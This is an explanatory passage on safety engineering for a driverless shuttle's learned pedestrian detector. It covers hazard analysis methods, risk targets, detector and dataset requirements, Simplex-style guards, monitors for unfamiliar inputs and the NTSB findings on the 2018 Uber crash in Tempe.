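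A fault tree shows how failures can combine to cause a harm. Engineers start from the harm, here a collision with a person in the shuttle's path, and work backwards to its causes. They join causes with an "or" where any one is enough and with an "and" where all are necessary. Brake failure alone can cause the collision, so it is joined to the other causes with an "or". If the shuttle also has a separate obstacle radar, a missed detection leads to a collision only when both the detector and the radar miss the person, so those two failures are joined with an "and". If the detector misses one person in 10,000, the radar misses one in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss one person in a million.

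The tree also leads engineers to look for causes that the branches share. One power supply may feed both sensors, or heavy spray may blind both. If the radar misses half of the people whom the detector misses, the combined rate is one in 20,000, which is fifty times worse than if the two sensors' misses were independent. HAZOP does not include this calculation. But fault trees are poorly suited to representing accidents in which nothing fails.

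Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failures" for cases where the components meet their requirements but interact in a way that nobody foresaw, often because engineers drew the system boundary too narrowly and left out the people and organisations around the machine. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, addresses such failures. Engineers draw a diagram that includes the people and shows who or what controls what. For every command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long.

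Suppose a shuttle has stopped after a bump and a remote operator can order it to drive on. The order is unsafe if somebody is lying just in front of the shuttle, below the camera's view. An accident could then happen even though the camera and radio link work, the operator follows the procedure and the shuttle carries out the order. The Commission's regulation allows a vehicle to leave its safe stop only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone, and a remote operator must have a view of the surroundings. STPA would lead engineers to ask whether that view includes the metre in front of the bumper. They could then require the shuttle to reject the order until a sensor has checked that space.

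STPA has also proved useful outside transport. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a team that applied it to software that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases the team found previously unrecognised hazards that came from how people and institutions used the system. STPA does not produce probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to show that a hazard is rare enough.

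ISO 21448, an automotive standard, covers harm from a function that works as designed, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). For ten minutes on January mornings, the shuttle turns east into a low sun and its camera can't pick out the crossing ahead in the glare. The camera and software work correctly, but the design isn't good enough for this situation. The Commission makes the same distinction when it separates hazards caused by malfunctions from those caused by factors such as missed detections, fog and shadows. The earlier definition of a fault by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues is broader and would include the weakness in the design.

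Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such weaknesses, estimate how often each occurs, and then improve the function or restrict its use. They might add a radar, or make the shuttle slow down on that stretch during those ten minutes. They also search for unknown triggers by driving the route and varying simulated scenes. A HAZOP table or a fault tree would include "the detector misses a person", but neither method would lead engineers to check the angle of the sun. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, but deliberate attacks need a separate threat analysis.

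### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

No method of hazard analysis can determine when engineers should stop reducing a risk. Hawkins and colleagues observe that society has often left this judgement to an accountable person, such as a driver or a doctor, who makes it case by case. When a machine takes over the task, its designers have to make the judgement in advance and write it down.

British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator can make this calculation for the shuttles using the Commission's regulation, which suggests that manufacturers could aim for 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At that rate, the fleet, which operates for 80,000 hours a year, would average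 0.008 deaths a year, or one every 125 years.

Suppose an extra sensor would halve that risk and the town values preventing one death at €2 million. The sensor is then worth €8,000 a year across the fleet, or €400 per shuttle. If the town considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, it must buy the sensor if it costs up to €1,200 per shuttle per year. A full calculation would also count injuries. The weak point is the estimate that the sensor halves the risk, because such estimates are usually guesses for a learned component.

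Aviation uses a much smaller number, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. *AMJ25.1309*, advisory material for certifying large aircraft in Europe, explains how it was derived. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about 10% of them. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Nobody could check that total until every system had been analysed. *AMJ25.1309* therefore assumes, arbitrarily by its own account, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing the limit equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

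The International Federation of Airworthiness also derives 10⁻⁹, but from a worse accident record. In its account, systems caused four accidents in every 10 million hours, and the target of fewer than one was meant as an improvement. On either account, 10⁻⁹ applies to a single failure condition and depends on a chosen round number, so it is not a universal standard of safety. The shuttle's engineers can use the same method by starting from a record of real accidents, setting a total and dividing it among the hazards. If they started from the Commission's 10⁻⁷ and had ten serious hazards, each would get 10⁻⁸.

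Most proposals for driverless vehicles compare them with human drivers. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. People disagree about which human driver to use for the comparison. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), Britain's Department for Transport recalls three options that the Law Commissions put forward: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise their opinions differed. Some respondents to a later call for evidence, which the Department for Transport summarised separately, wanted a stricter comparison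 because the public tolerates far less risk from trains and aircraft than from drivers.

Some evidence suggests that a driverless service can be safer than the average human driver. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, on 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. A company can make such a comparison only after its vehicles have driven a very long distance. The Department declined to set a numerical target partly because early British services will be too small to show whether they meet one. It also points out that accident rates vary by type of road, and that accident figures become available too late to inform a decision on whether to authorise a vehicle.

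### The "competent and careful" driver

As quoted by the Department for Transport, the United Nations' new regulation on automated driving requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It describes this as a general concept, and there is no agreed way to measure it. UN News (2026) reported the regulation's adoption in June, but a later notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months to object before it counts as adopted.

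One approach is to use a computer model of the driver. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, includes two such models. Engineers simulate a dangerous situation, and if the model driver avoids the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. The first model driver starts to react when a car in the next lane drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model driver brakes harder as the threat grows.

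In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models against real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from American recordings in which another car had cut in sharply. In each one they removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at constant speed and let the model take over. The first model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier, which the researchers thought might be excessive caution. The sample favours the humans, because it contains only attentive drivers who avoided a crash by braking. Still, the first model did not match these drivers, and a competent and careful driver ought to.

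How engineers describe a situation also affects the test result. To simulate a real manoeuvre, they reduce it to a few numbers, such as the other car's speed and distance. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared real manoeuvres with the simplified versions under Regulation 157 and found that the choice of numbers significantly changed the outcomes. A manufacturer could therefore pass or fail depending on how someone summarised the traffic.

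The other approach is to judge behaviour, as a driving examiner does. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for examiners. British agencies have adapted their examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, and the Department for Transport proposes to define the standard by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as such drivers. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an examiner may watch a shuttle for days without seeing the one person in 10,000 whom it fails to detect.

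The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same shuttle. A human driver with the timing and braking of the first model in Regulation 157 would need about 13 metres to stop from 25 km/h. The shuttle brakes more gently but reacts faster, so it needs 11.5 metres. Judged on stopping distance alone, it could pass a crowded bus stop at full speed and still compare well with the model, but an examiner would probably fail it for not slowing down.

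Draft guidance from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations, permits both readings. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and could combine approaches, and authorities would not presume any approach to be better than the others. UNECE has scheduled the draft for possible adoption in March 2027. Until regulators settle on a method, a manufacturer would be wise to satisfy both readings, since each covers a weakness in the other.

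### Deriving a requirement for the detector

Once engineers have identified the hazards and set a risk target, they can work out what the detector must do. The shuttle needs 11.5 metres to stop from its top speed, so with a margin of 2 metres the detector must confirm a person by the time the shuttle is 13.5 metres away. If people on the route become visible at 20 metres, the detector must confirm them while the shuttle travels 6.5 metres. The shuttle covers that distance in 0.94 seconds, enough time for the camera to capture about nine frames.

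Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same person nine times in a row is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹, a failure rate associated with aviation. This figure assumes that one detection is enough. Designers normally require several detections before they treat a person as confirmed, so that the vehicle doesn't brake for every momentary false detection. If the software needs three detections in nine frames, the chance of failure rises to about three in a million, even with independent misses.

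The larger problem is that the misses are not independent. The nine frames show the same person in the same coat and light, against the same background, so whatever hid the person in the first frame will probably hide them in the next. The scrubland film in *Moving Like a Human* had three gaps in detection that were longer than the shuttle's nine-frame window. If the misses had been independent, at the film's average rate of 28%, the chance of a single gap that long would have been about one in a thousand, even at only ten frames a second.

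If there is one person in 10,000 whom the detector misses in every frame, the true failure rate is about 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the calculated rate of 10⁻⁹. This is hard to detect from the average miss rate over all frames, which rises only from 10% to about 10.01%. Engineers should therefore write the requirement for each encounter with a person, and testers should count the people the detector failed to confirm in time.

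The risk target limits how often the detector may miss a person. Suppose each shuttle meets one person an hour whom it would hit if it did not brake, and that one in 50 such collisions is fatal at this speed. To stay within 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, the detector may miss at most five of these people in a million. At a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the fleet would hit eight people a year and kill one about every six years, which is twenty times the target rate. Either the detector must improve or a separate guard must catch at least 19 of every 20 people it misses. The detector's limit must in fact be lower, because the 10⁻⁷ target also covers brake failures and other hazards.

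A first version of the requirement might read: "In all operating conditions, the detector shall confirm every person on the route by 13.5 metres, with no more than five failures per million encounters." Hawkins and colleagues recommend that experts review such requirements and engineers simulate a system that meets them exactly to see whether it is safe. Here the simulation would soon produce a collision, because a person still on the pavement when the shuttle is 13.5 metres away isn't yet on the route but can step onto it in the 1.9 seconds the shuttle takes to cover that distance. At 5 km/h, the highest walking speed for which the Commission requires a vehicle to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian, a person covers 2.7 metres in that time. The detector must therefore also confirm people within 2.7 metres of the shuttle's path and report which way they are moving.

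The calculation also gives limits for the operating conditions. To leave the detector nine frames in which to react, the shuttle has to slow to about 20 km/h when it can see only 15 metres, and to 14 km/h when it can see only 10 metres. Where a parked van could hide a person until the shuttle is 8 metres away, the shuttle must be travelling at about 17 km/h or less to stop with its 2-metre margin, even if the detector reacts to the first frame. Limiting speed beside parked vans is therefore a requirement on the decision software, because improving the detector cannot solve the problem.

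Braking hard to protect people outside the shuttle can endanger those inside. For vehicles with standing passengers, the Commission generally limits acceleration and braking to 2.4 m/s² in ordinary driving, and also limits how abruptly they may change. To stop within both limits, the shuttle would need to confirm a person while they were still about 17 metres away, which leaves the detector four frames. The shuttle's 3 m/s² is therefore an emergency stop and should not happen at every crossing. Yet when people step into the road, the Commission assumes that a vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², even with passengers standing. A real manufacturer would have to fit stronger brakes, lower the top speed or justify the difference.

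Engineers then translate the requirement into quantities that a neural network's developers can measure. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish performance requirements, such as placing an object within five pixels of its true position, from robustness requirements, such as finding a person in any pose and any expected lighting. They warn against a single overall score because some errors are worse than others. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more likely to kill somebody than one that reads it as 30 mph.

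### Requirements on training and test data

The requirements also have to cover the data from which the detector learns. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the final draft of a specification for AI in vehicles, accordingly includes a safety analysis of the dataset as well as requirements for it. Hawkins and colleagues group data requirements under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For the shuttle's detector, they might be as follows:

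| Requirement | Check | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the images resemble those that the shuttle's camera will take | Compare the height, angle and lens of each source camera with the shuttle's | Most images come from cars, whose cameras sit lower |
| Completeness: the images cover the operating conditions | Count the people in each combination of light, weather, distance and type of person | The set has no wheelchair users at night |
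| Balance: each group has enough examples to learn from and to test on | Report the numbers and the miss rate for each group | Good results for common groups hide bad results for a rare one |
| Accuracy: the labels mark the right people in the right places | Have two people label a sample separately and an expert settle their differences | Labellers skip people who are half hidden |

The relevance of data depends on details that a person looking at the images may not notice. For software that reads X-rays in British hospitals, Hawkins and colleagues would require images typical of the machines used there, because machines elsewhere may process images differently and leave different traces in them. When developers have to use data from a similar system, such as an experimental version of a vehicle, they should record why the difference does not matter, so that others can challenge the reason.

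Covering every combination of conditions takes a lot of data, because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. Four levels of light, three kinds of weather, six types of person, three distances and two degrees of concealment make 432 combinations. At 100 labelled people per combination, developers would need 43,200. Some combinations, such as a half-hidden wheelchair user in snow at dusk, will rarely occur during recording. Developers can stage them with volunteers or generate them in a simulator, but they have to check that the artificial images are realistic enough.

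Balance is a separate requirement because a dataset can cover every group and still contain very few examples of some. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which had excellent reported accuracy although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. On the shuttle's route, suppose one person in 200 uses a wheelchair. A test set of 10,000 people then includes 50 wheelchair users. If the detector misses ten of them, it misses a fifth of the group, but its overall miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The developers should therefore collect more examples of wheelchair users than a random sample from the route would contain. When they estimate the overall rate for the fleet, they have to weight each group by its real share of the people on the route.

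Errors in the labels affect both training and testing. If labellers routinely skip people who are half hidden behind cars, the detector learns to miss such people, and the test counts those misses as correct. Labelling rules have to be precise enough to prevent this. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, for example, that labellers mark a pedestrian's position by the part of the body closest to the road. Experts also make mistakes. In one study of retinal images that they cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists discussed their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

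Hawkins and colleagues also require separate datasets for developing the model, for the developers' own tests and for verification. The shuttle's developers should assign each whole day of recording to one set rather than split the video at random. At ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split would put nearly the same picture of the same person in all three sets. The detector could then score well in verification by recognising people it had already seen. For the same reason, the developers should check that passengers who wait at the same stop every morning do not appear in more than one set.

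## Guarding a learned component with simpler checks

The shuttle's detector must miss no more than five people in a million, and a neural network is unlikely to meet that limit on its own. Engineers can guard the network with simpler checks so that a wrong output doesn't necessarily cause harm.

### The Simplex pattern

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but not that a faster one is. They run the fast program where it cannot interfere with the slow one, let it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them, and set a timer. When it finishes, they check in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct and usually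 arrives quickly.

Steering commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say which command is correct. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, only requires engineers to know whether a simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. It works in five steps:

1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
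3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise, a switch hands control to the simple controller.
5. The complex controller regains control once the system is well within its safe limits.

The prediction is necessary because a system may be unable to avoid breaking a rule even though it has not broken one yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. If the shuttle's simple controller only brakes, a speed of v metres per second is safe d metres from an obstacle when 0.5v + v²/6 is no more than d. For example, the shuttle must be travelling at 15 km/h or less when it is five metres from a parked car. If the complex controller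 regained control the moment this condition held again, the two controllers might alternate rapidly and jolt the passengers, so engineers require some margin before the switch back.

The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, but a second controller uses the simpler, well-understood control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the limits within which the second controller could fly it.

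The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system's designers didn't have to anticipate every reason a pilot might dive.

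Engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part acts in time and works correctly whatever the complex part does. They must also design a new switching rule for each system (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In return, they no longer need to verify the learned controller completely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting that controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold.

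### A geofence for a drone

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is an aviation standard for this approach, called runtime assurance, which checks and limits a function during operation. An aircraft maker can use it as an alternative to the usual evidence about how engineers designed the function, and can later upgrade the complex function with fewer changes to the approval.

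In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the main rules from a draft of this edition. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same assurance level as the job that the complex function performs. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, all three must meet the most demanding level. The makers must also show that, at every point in the intended operation, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

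A geofence, a boundary that a drone must not cross, is simple to guard because the guard can find the drone's position without interpreting images. An unmanned aircraft crossed such a boundary in 2010, when an MQ-8 Fire Scout stopped responding to commands during testing and entered protected airspace around Washington.

Many commercial drones already have geofences. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that these typically share the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. NASA's prototype, Safeguard, is a separate unit that combines its own satellite receiver with motion sensors and an altimeter. The motion sensors matter because buildings can block or reflect satellite signals.

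Safeguard uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the outermost one. The second is set inside it by the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. For example, a drone that lost power while flying at 15 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground, would fall for about 3.2 seconds and travel up to 48 metres horizontally, ignoring air resistance and wind. If the drone reaches the second boundary, Safeguard signals the system that ends the flight, for example by cutting the motors. The third boundary, further in, triggers a warning so that the pilot or autopilot can turn back. The gaps between the boundaries shrink when the drone slows down.

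NASA (2020) tested Safeguard by deliberately ending flights near a boundary, and studied how wind and the slowing propellers affected the aircraft's fall. Later NASA tests went beyond geofencing. Ancel (2024) describes small drones, intended for cities, with a separate system that assessed risks in flight and could start a contingency manoeuvre without relying on the autopilot.

### Guards for systems that must see

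A geofence would keep the shuttle on its route but would not protect anyone standing on the route. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements for systems that need learned perception. The table gives the main ones, using the shuttle's list of detected objects as an example.

| Arrangement | What engineers may claim | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | Only what the evidence about the learned components supports | A serious error in perception or planning |
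| A guard checks actions against the same object list | The actions are safe if the list is right | A person missing from the list |
| A guard has its own learned perception and its own list | Some improvement, of unknown size | A person whom both systems miss; false alarms when the lists disagree |
| Different learned perception systems contribute to one list | Weak assurance of the list and of the whole system | A person whom all of them miss; a mistake in combining their results |
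| A conventional backup has its own sensor | Strong assurance against the hazards it covers | Other hazards; interventions too harsh or frequent to tolerate |

Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with roughly one failure in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion. The failure rate for strong assurance is therefore about a thousandth of the rate for modest assurance.

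Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a rule that a guard on actions can enforce. It sets the minimum distance, d, that a vehicle must keep from the one ahead:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear vehicle and w is the speed of the front vehicle. The rear vehicle takes time t to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front vehicle brakes at no more than B. The formula takes the distance the rear vehicle covers while responding and braking, and subtracts the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping. A negative result counts as zero.

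Suppose the shuttle follows a car at 25 km/h. The shuttle responds in half a second, might accelerate at 1 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 3 m/s². If the car can brake at 8 m/s², the shuttle must stay at least 9.8 metres behind it. For a stationary car the minimum rises to 12.8 metres, or to the usual stopping distance of 11.5 metres if the shuttle cannot accelerate during the half-second. The guard calculates this minimum for every vehicle ahead and brakes if the real gap is smaller.

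The calculation is simple enough to verify thoroughly, but it depends on the object list. If the list places the car two metres too far away, the guard lets the shuttle get two metres too close. If the perception system misses a person, the guard has no distance to check and lets the shuttle drive on. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise RSS and similar proposals for this, and conclude that everything then depends on the emergency backup.

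A backup also has gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention the counterargument that although accidents have many causes, a vehicle can do little in the last second except brake or swerve. A small set of guards might therefore be enough if engineers can show that it always selects the right response.

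In a nuclear power station, an operational system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar structure for vehicles, with diverse learned perception, a guard on actions, and a conventional backup behind both. They also suggest different backups for different circumstances, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic, and cameras with speed control on a motorway. Another assured component would have to recognise the circumstances and select the backup.

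### When different components miss the same person

Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to argue that two different perception systems, each missing one person in 10,000, will together miss only one in 100 million. The argument assumes that the misses are independent, but no feasible test could establish independence at that level, and there is no strong reason to expect it.

Two systems can fail together even if they share no software, sensors or training data, because some people are hard for any system to recognise. Suppose one person in 1,000 on the shuttle's route is a hard case, and each system misses a tenth of the hard cases and nobody else. Each system then misses one person in 10,000. Even if their misses among the hard cases are independent, both systems will miss the same person in a hundredth of those cases, or one person in 100,000 overall. That is twice the shuttle's limit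 and a thousand times the rate found by multiplying the two systems' overall miss rates.

Developers also cannot expect to eliminate hard cases by collecting more of them, since new ones seem to keep appearing. Bloomfield and Rushby refer to an accident involving a Cruise driverless taxi and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

This objection disproves the claim of one in 100 million, but the second system in the example still removes nine-tenths of the misses. Engineers can gain more by choosing systems with different weaknesses. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where a software fault affects every identical copy and using different designs is the established defence. For systems with learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or types of sensor. For example, a camera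 may miss a person in a dark coat at night whom lidar can detect, because lidar measures distance with its own laser light, although heavy spray may cause both sensors to fail.

Engineers should therefore test the second system on the people the first one missed. If the shuttle's detector misses one person in 10,000, the guard has to catch 19 out of 20 of those missed. Catching 19 out of 20 ordinary pedestrians in daylight would be poor evidence that it can. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can justify modest confidence that the two systems are independent and can reveal signs that they are not.

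### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of guard looks for signs that the learned component cannot handle an input. Hodge and colleagues include inputs outside the operating conditions, inputs too rare in the training data, and inputs the network failed to learn to handle despite adequate data. For example, developers may choose the training settings with the best overall score and get a model that never learned one particular road sign.

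Engineers have four common ways to detect such inputs:

- **Confidence.** The monitor raises an alarm when the network's score for its own answer is low. This is cheap, but networks can give high scores to wrong answers, and a pedestrian detector may produce no score at all for a person it has missed.
- **Distance.** The network turns each image into a list of numbers. The monitor measures how far this list lies from those of the training images.
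- **Reconstruction or likelihood.** A second network learns to rebuild familiar images, or to estimate how likely an image is. The monitor raises an alarm when the rebuilt image is poor or the estimated likelihood is low.
- **Disagreement.** Several networks, trained separately, process the same image. The monitor raises an alarm when their answers differ, at the cost of several times the computing.

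However, a learned component does not always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. All the detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear daylight lost far more accuracy in detecting people at night than in fog. Both conditions were unfamiliar, so engineers could not have learned which was more dangerous from an alarm for unfamiliarity alone. A distance monitor might also fail to react to the unlearned road sign, because the training data included images of it. Likelihood can be misleading too. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind found that a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its training photographs.

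False alarms are the main practical problem. Researchers often set the threshold so that a monitor accepts 95% of familiar images and rejects the other 5%. At ten frames a second, that produces 1,800 false alarms an hour in each shuttle. The shuttle cannot stop for each one, so engineers have to combine alarms over time.

If false alarms in successive frames were independent, a rule that required five alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 89 hours, which is still about 900 a year across the fleet. The rule also delays a real alarm by at least 0.4 seconds, because the monitor has to wait for four more frames. At top speed, a 0.4-second delay increases the shuttle's stopping distance from 11.5 to 14.3 metres.

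False alarms are not independent, though. Glare from a wet road may last for two seconds and cause 20 alarms in a row, which the five-frame rule would not filter out. Counting alarms over a longer period works better for slow changes such as gathering fog or a dirty lens. Over 30 seconds, a 5% false-alarm rate gives about 15 alarms in 300 frames. If dirt raised the alarm rate to 20%, the monitor would count about 60, and the shuttle could slow down well before conditions became dangerous. This makes the monitor useful for enforcing operating conditions, but it is too slow to protect a person who steps off the kerb in an unfamiliar costume.

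Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the perception system use what it already knows to predict what its sensors should show next, and investigate any large discrepancy. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanished, for example, the system could infer that an undetected white lorry was hiding it, and change lanes as a precaution. For the shuttle, such a check could keep a person on the object list when the detector loses them for a few frames, but it could not add a person whom no sensor had ever registered.

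### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car had several sensors, a human operator and a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but none of them prevented a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, explains why. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) on a lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

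| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
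| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. The software treated an object of type "other" as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

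At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. Braking for the full second at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the car's speed by 25 km/h.

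After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h), and she died at the scene.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the maximum speed Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed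 for, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, Uber had removed an existing backup and relied on a human operator instead.

The operator was a poor substitute. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to counter the complacency that automation encourages. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

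After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on braking priorities so that Uber's and Volvo's systems could operate together. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. This simulation is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar cases, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. But the changes show that the conflict between the two braking systems was an engineering problem that Uber could have solved before the crash.

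### Choosing an arrangement for the shuttle

The shuttle's engineers should begin with the limits a guard can enforce without learned perception. Using only the shuttle's position, its speed and a reliable map, a guard can keep the shuttle on its route, as a geofence does for a drone, and limit its speed at mapped bus stops and crossings. At 10 km/h, the shuttle can stop in 2.7 metres, so a speed limit beside a crowded stop reduces the risk even to people the detector misses.

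To protect people in the road, the engineers need a backup that has its own sensor and stops the shuttle for any solid object in its path. If the detector misses one person in 10,000, the fleet will need this backup about eight times a year. So few events would give little evidence that the backup works, so engineers would have to trigger it deliberately in tests.

The backup's false alarms could be far more common. If each shuttle stopped for a blowing bag or an overhanging branch once every 50 hours, the fleet would make 1,600 unnecessary emergency stops a year, or 200 for every person the backup was there to protect. Some would throw standing passengers to the floor. The operator would then be under pressure to make the backup less sensitive or to delay its response, as Uber did with its braking.

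A second learned perception system, acting before the backup, can reduce this pressure. It might detect the branch from 20 metres away, without identifying it, and slow the shuttle to 10 km/h. The shuttle could then come within three metres of the branch without triggering an emergency stop, and either pass it or stop gently. The backup must still be able to stop the shuttle when both learned systems classify the road as clear.

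## Designing against deliberate misuse and attack

A safeguard that copes with accidents may still fail against somebody who wants it to fail. Suppose the shuttle's detector and its obstacle radar both miss the same person one time in a million. The fleet would hit about 80,000 people a year if it didn't brake for them, so by chance it would hit one about every twelve years. But somebody who discovered a combination of clothing and light that defeats both sensors could recreate it every afternoon. Because the one-in-a-million figure measures only how often such circumstances arise by chance, designers cannot use it to predict how often somebody will create them deliberately.

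Engineers assess deliberate attacks by estimating how much time, skill and access an attacker would need, rather than a failure rate. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, in which people who may mean no harm use the system in ways its designers did not intend.

### Users, owners, bystanders and outsiders

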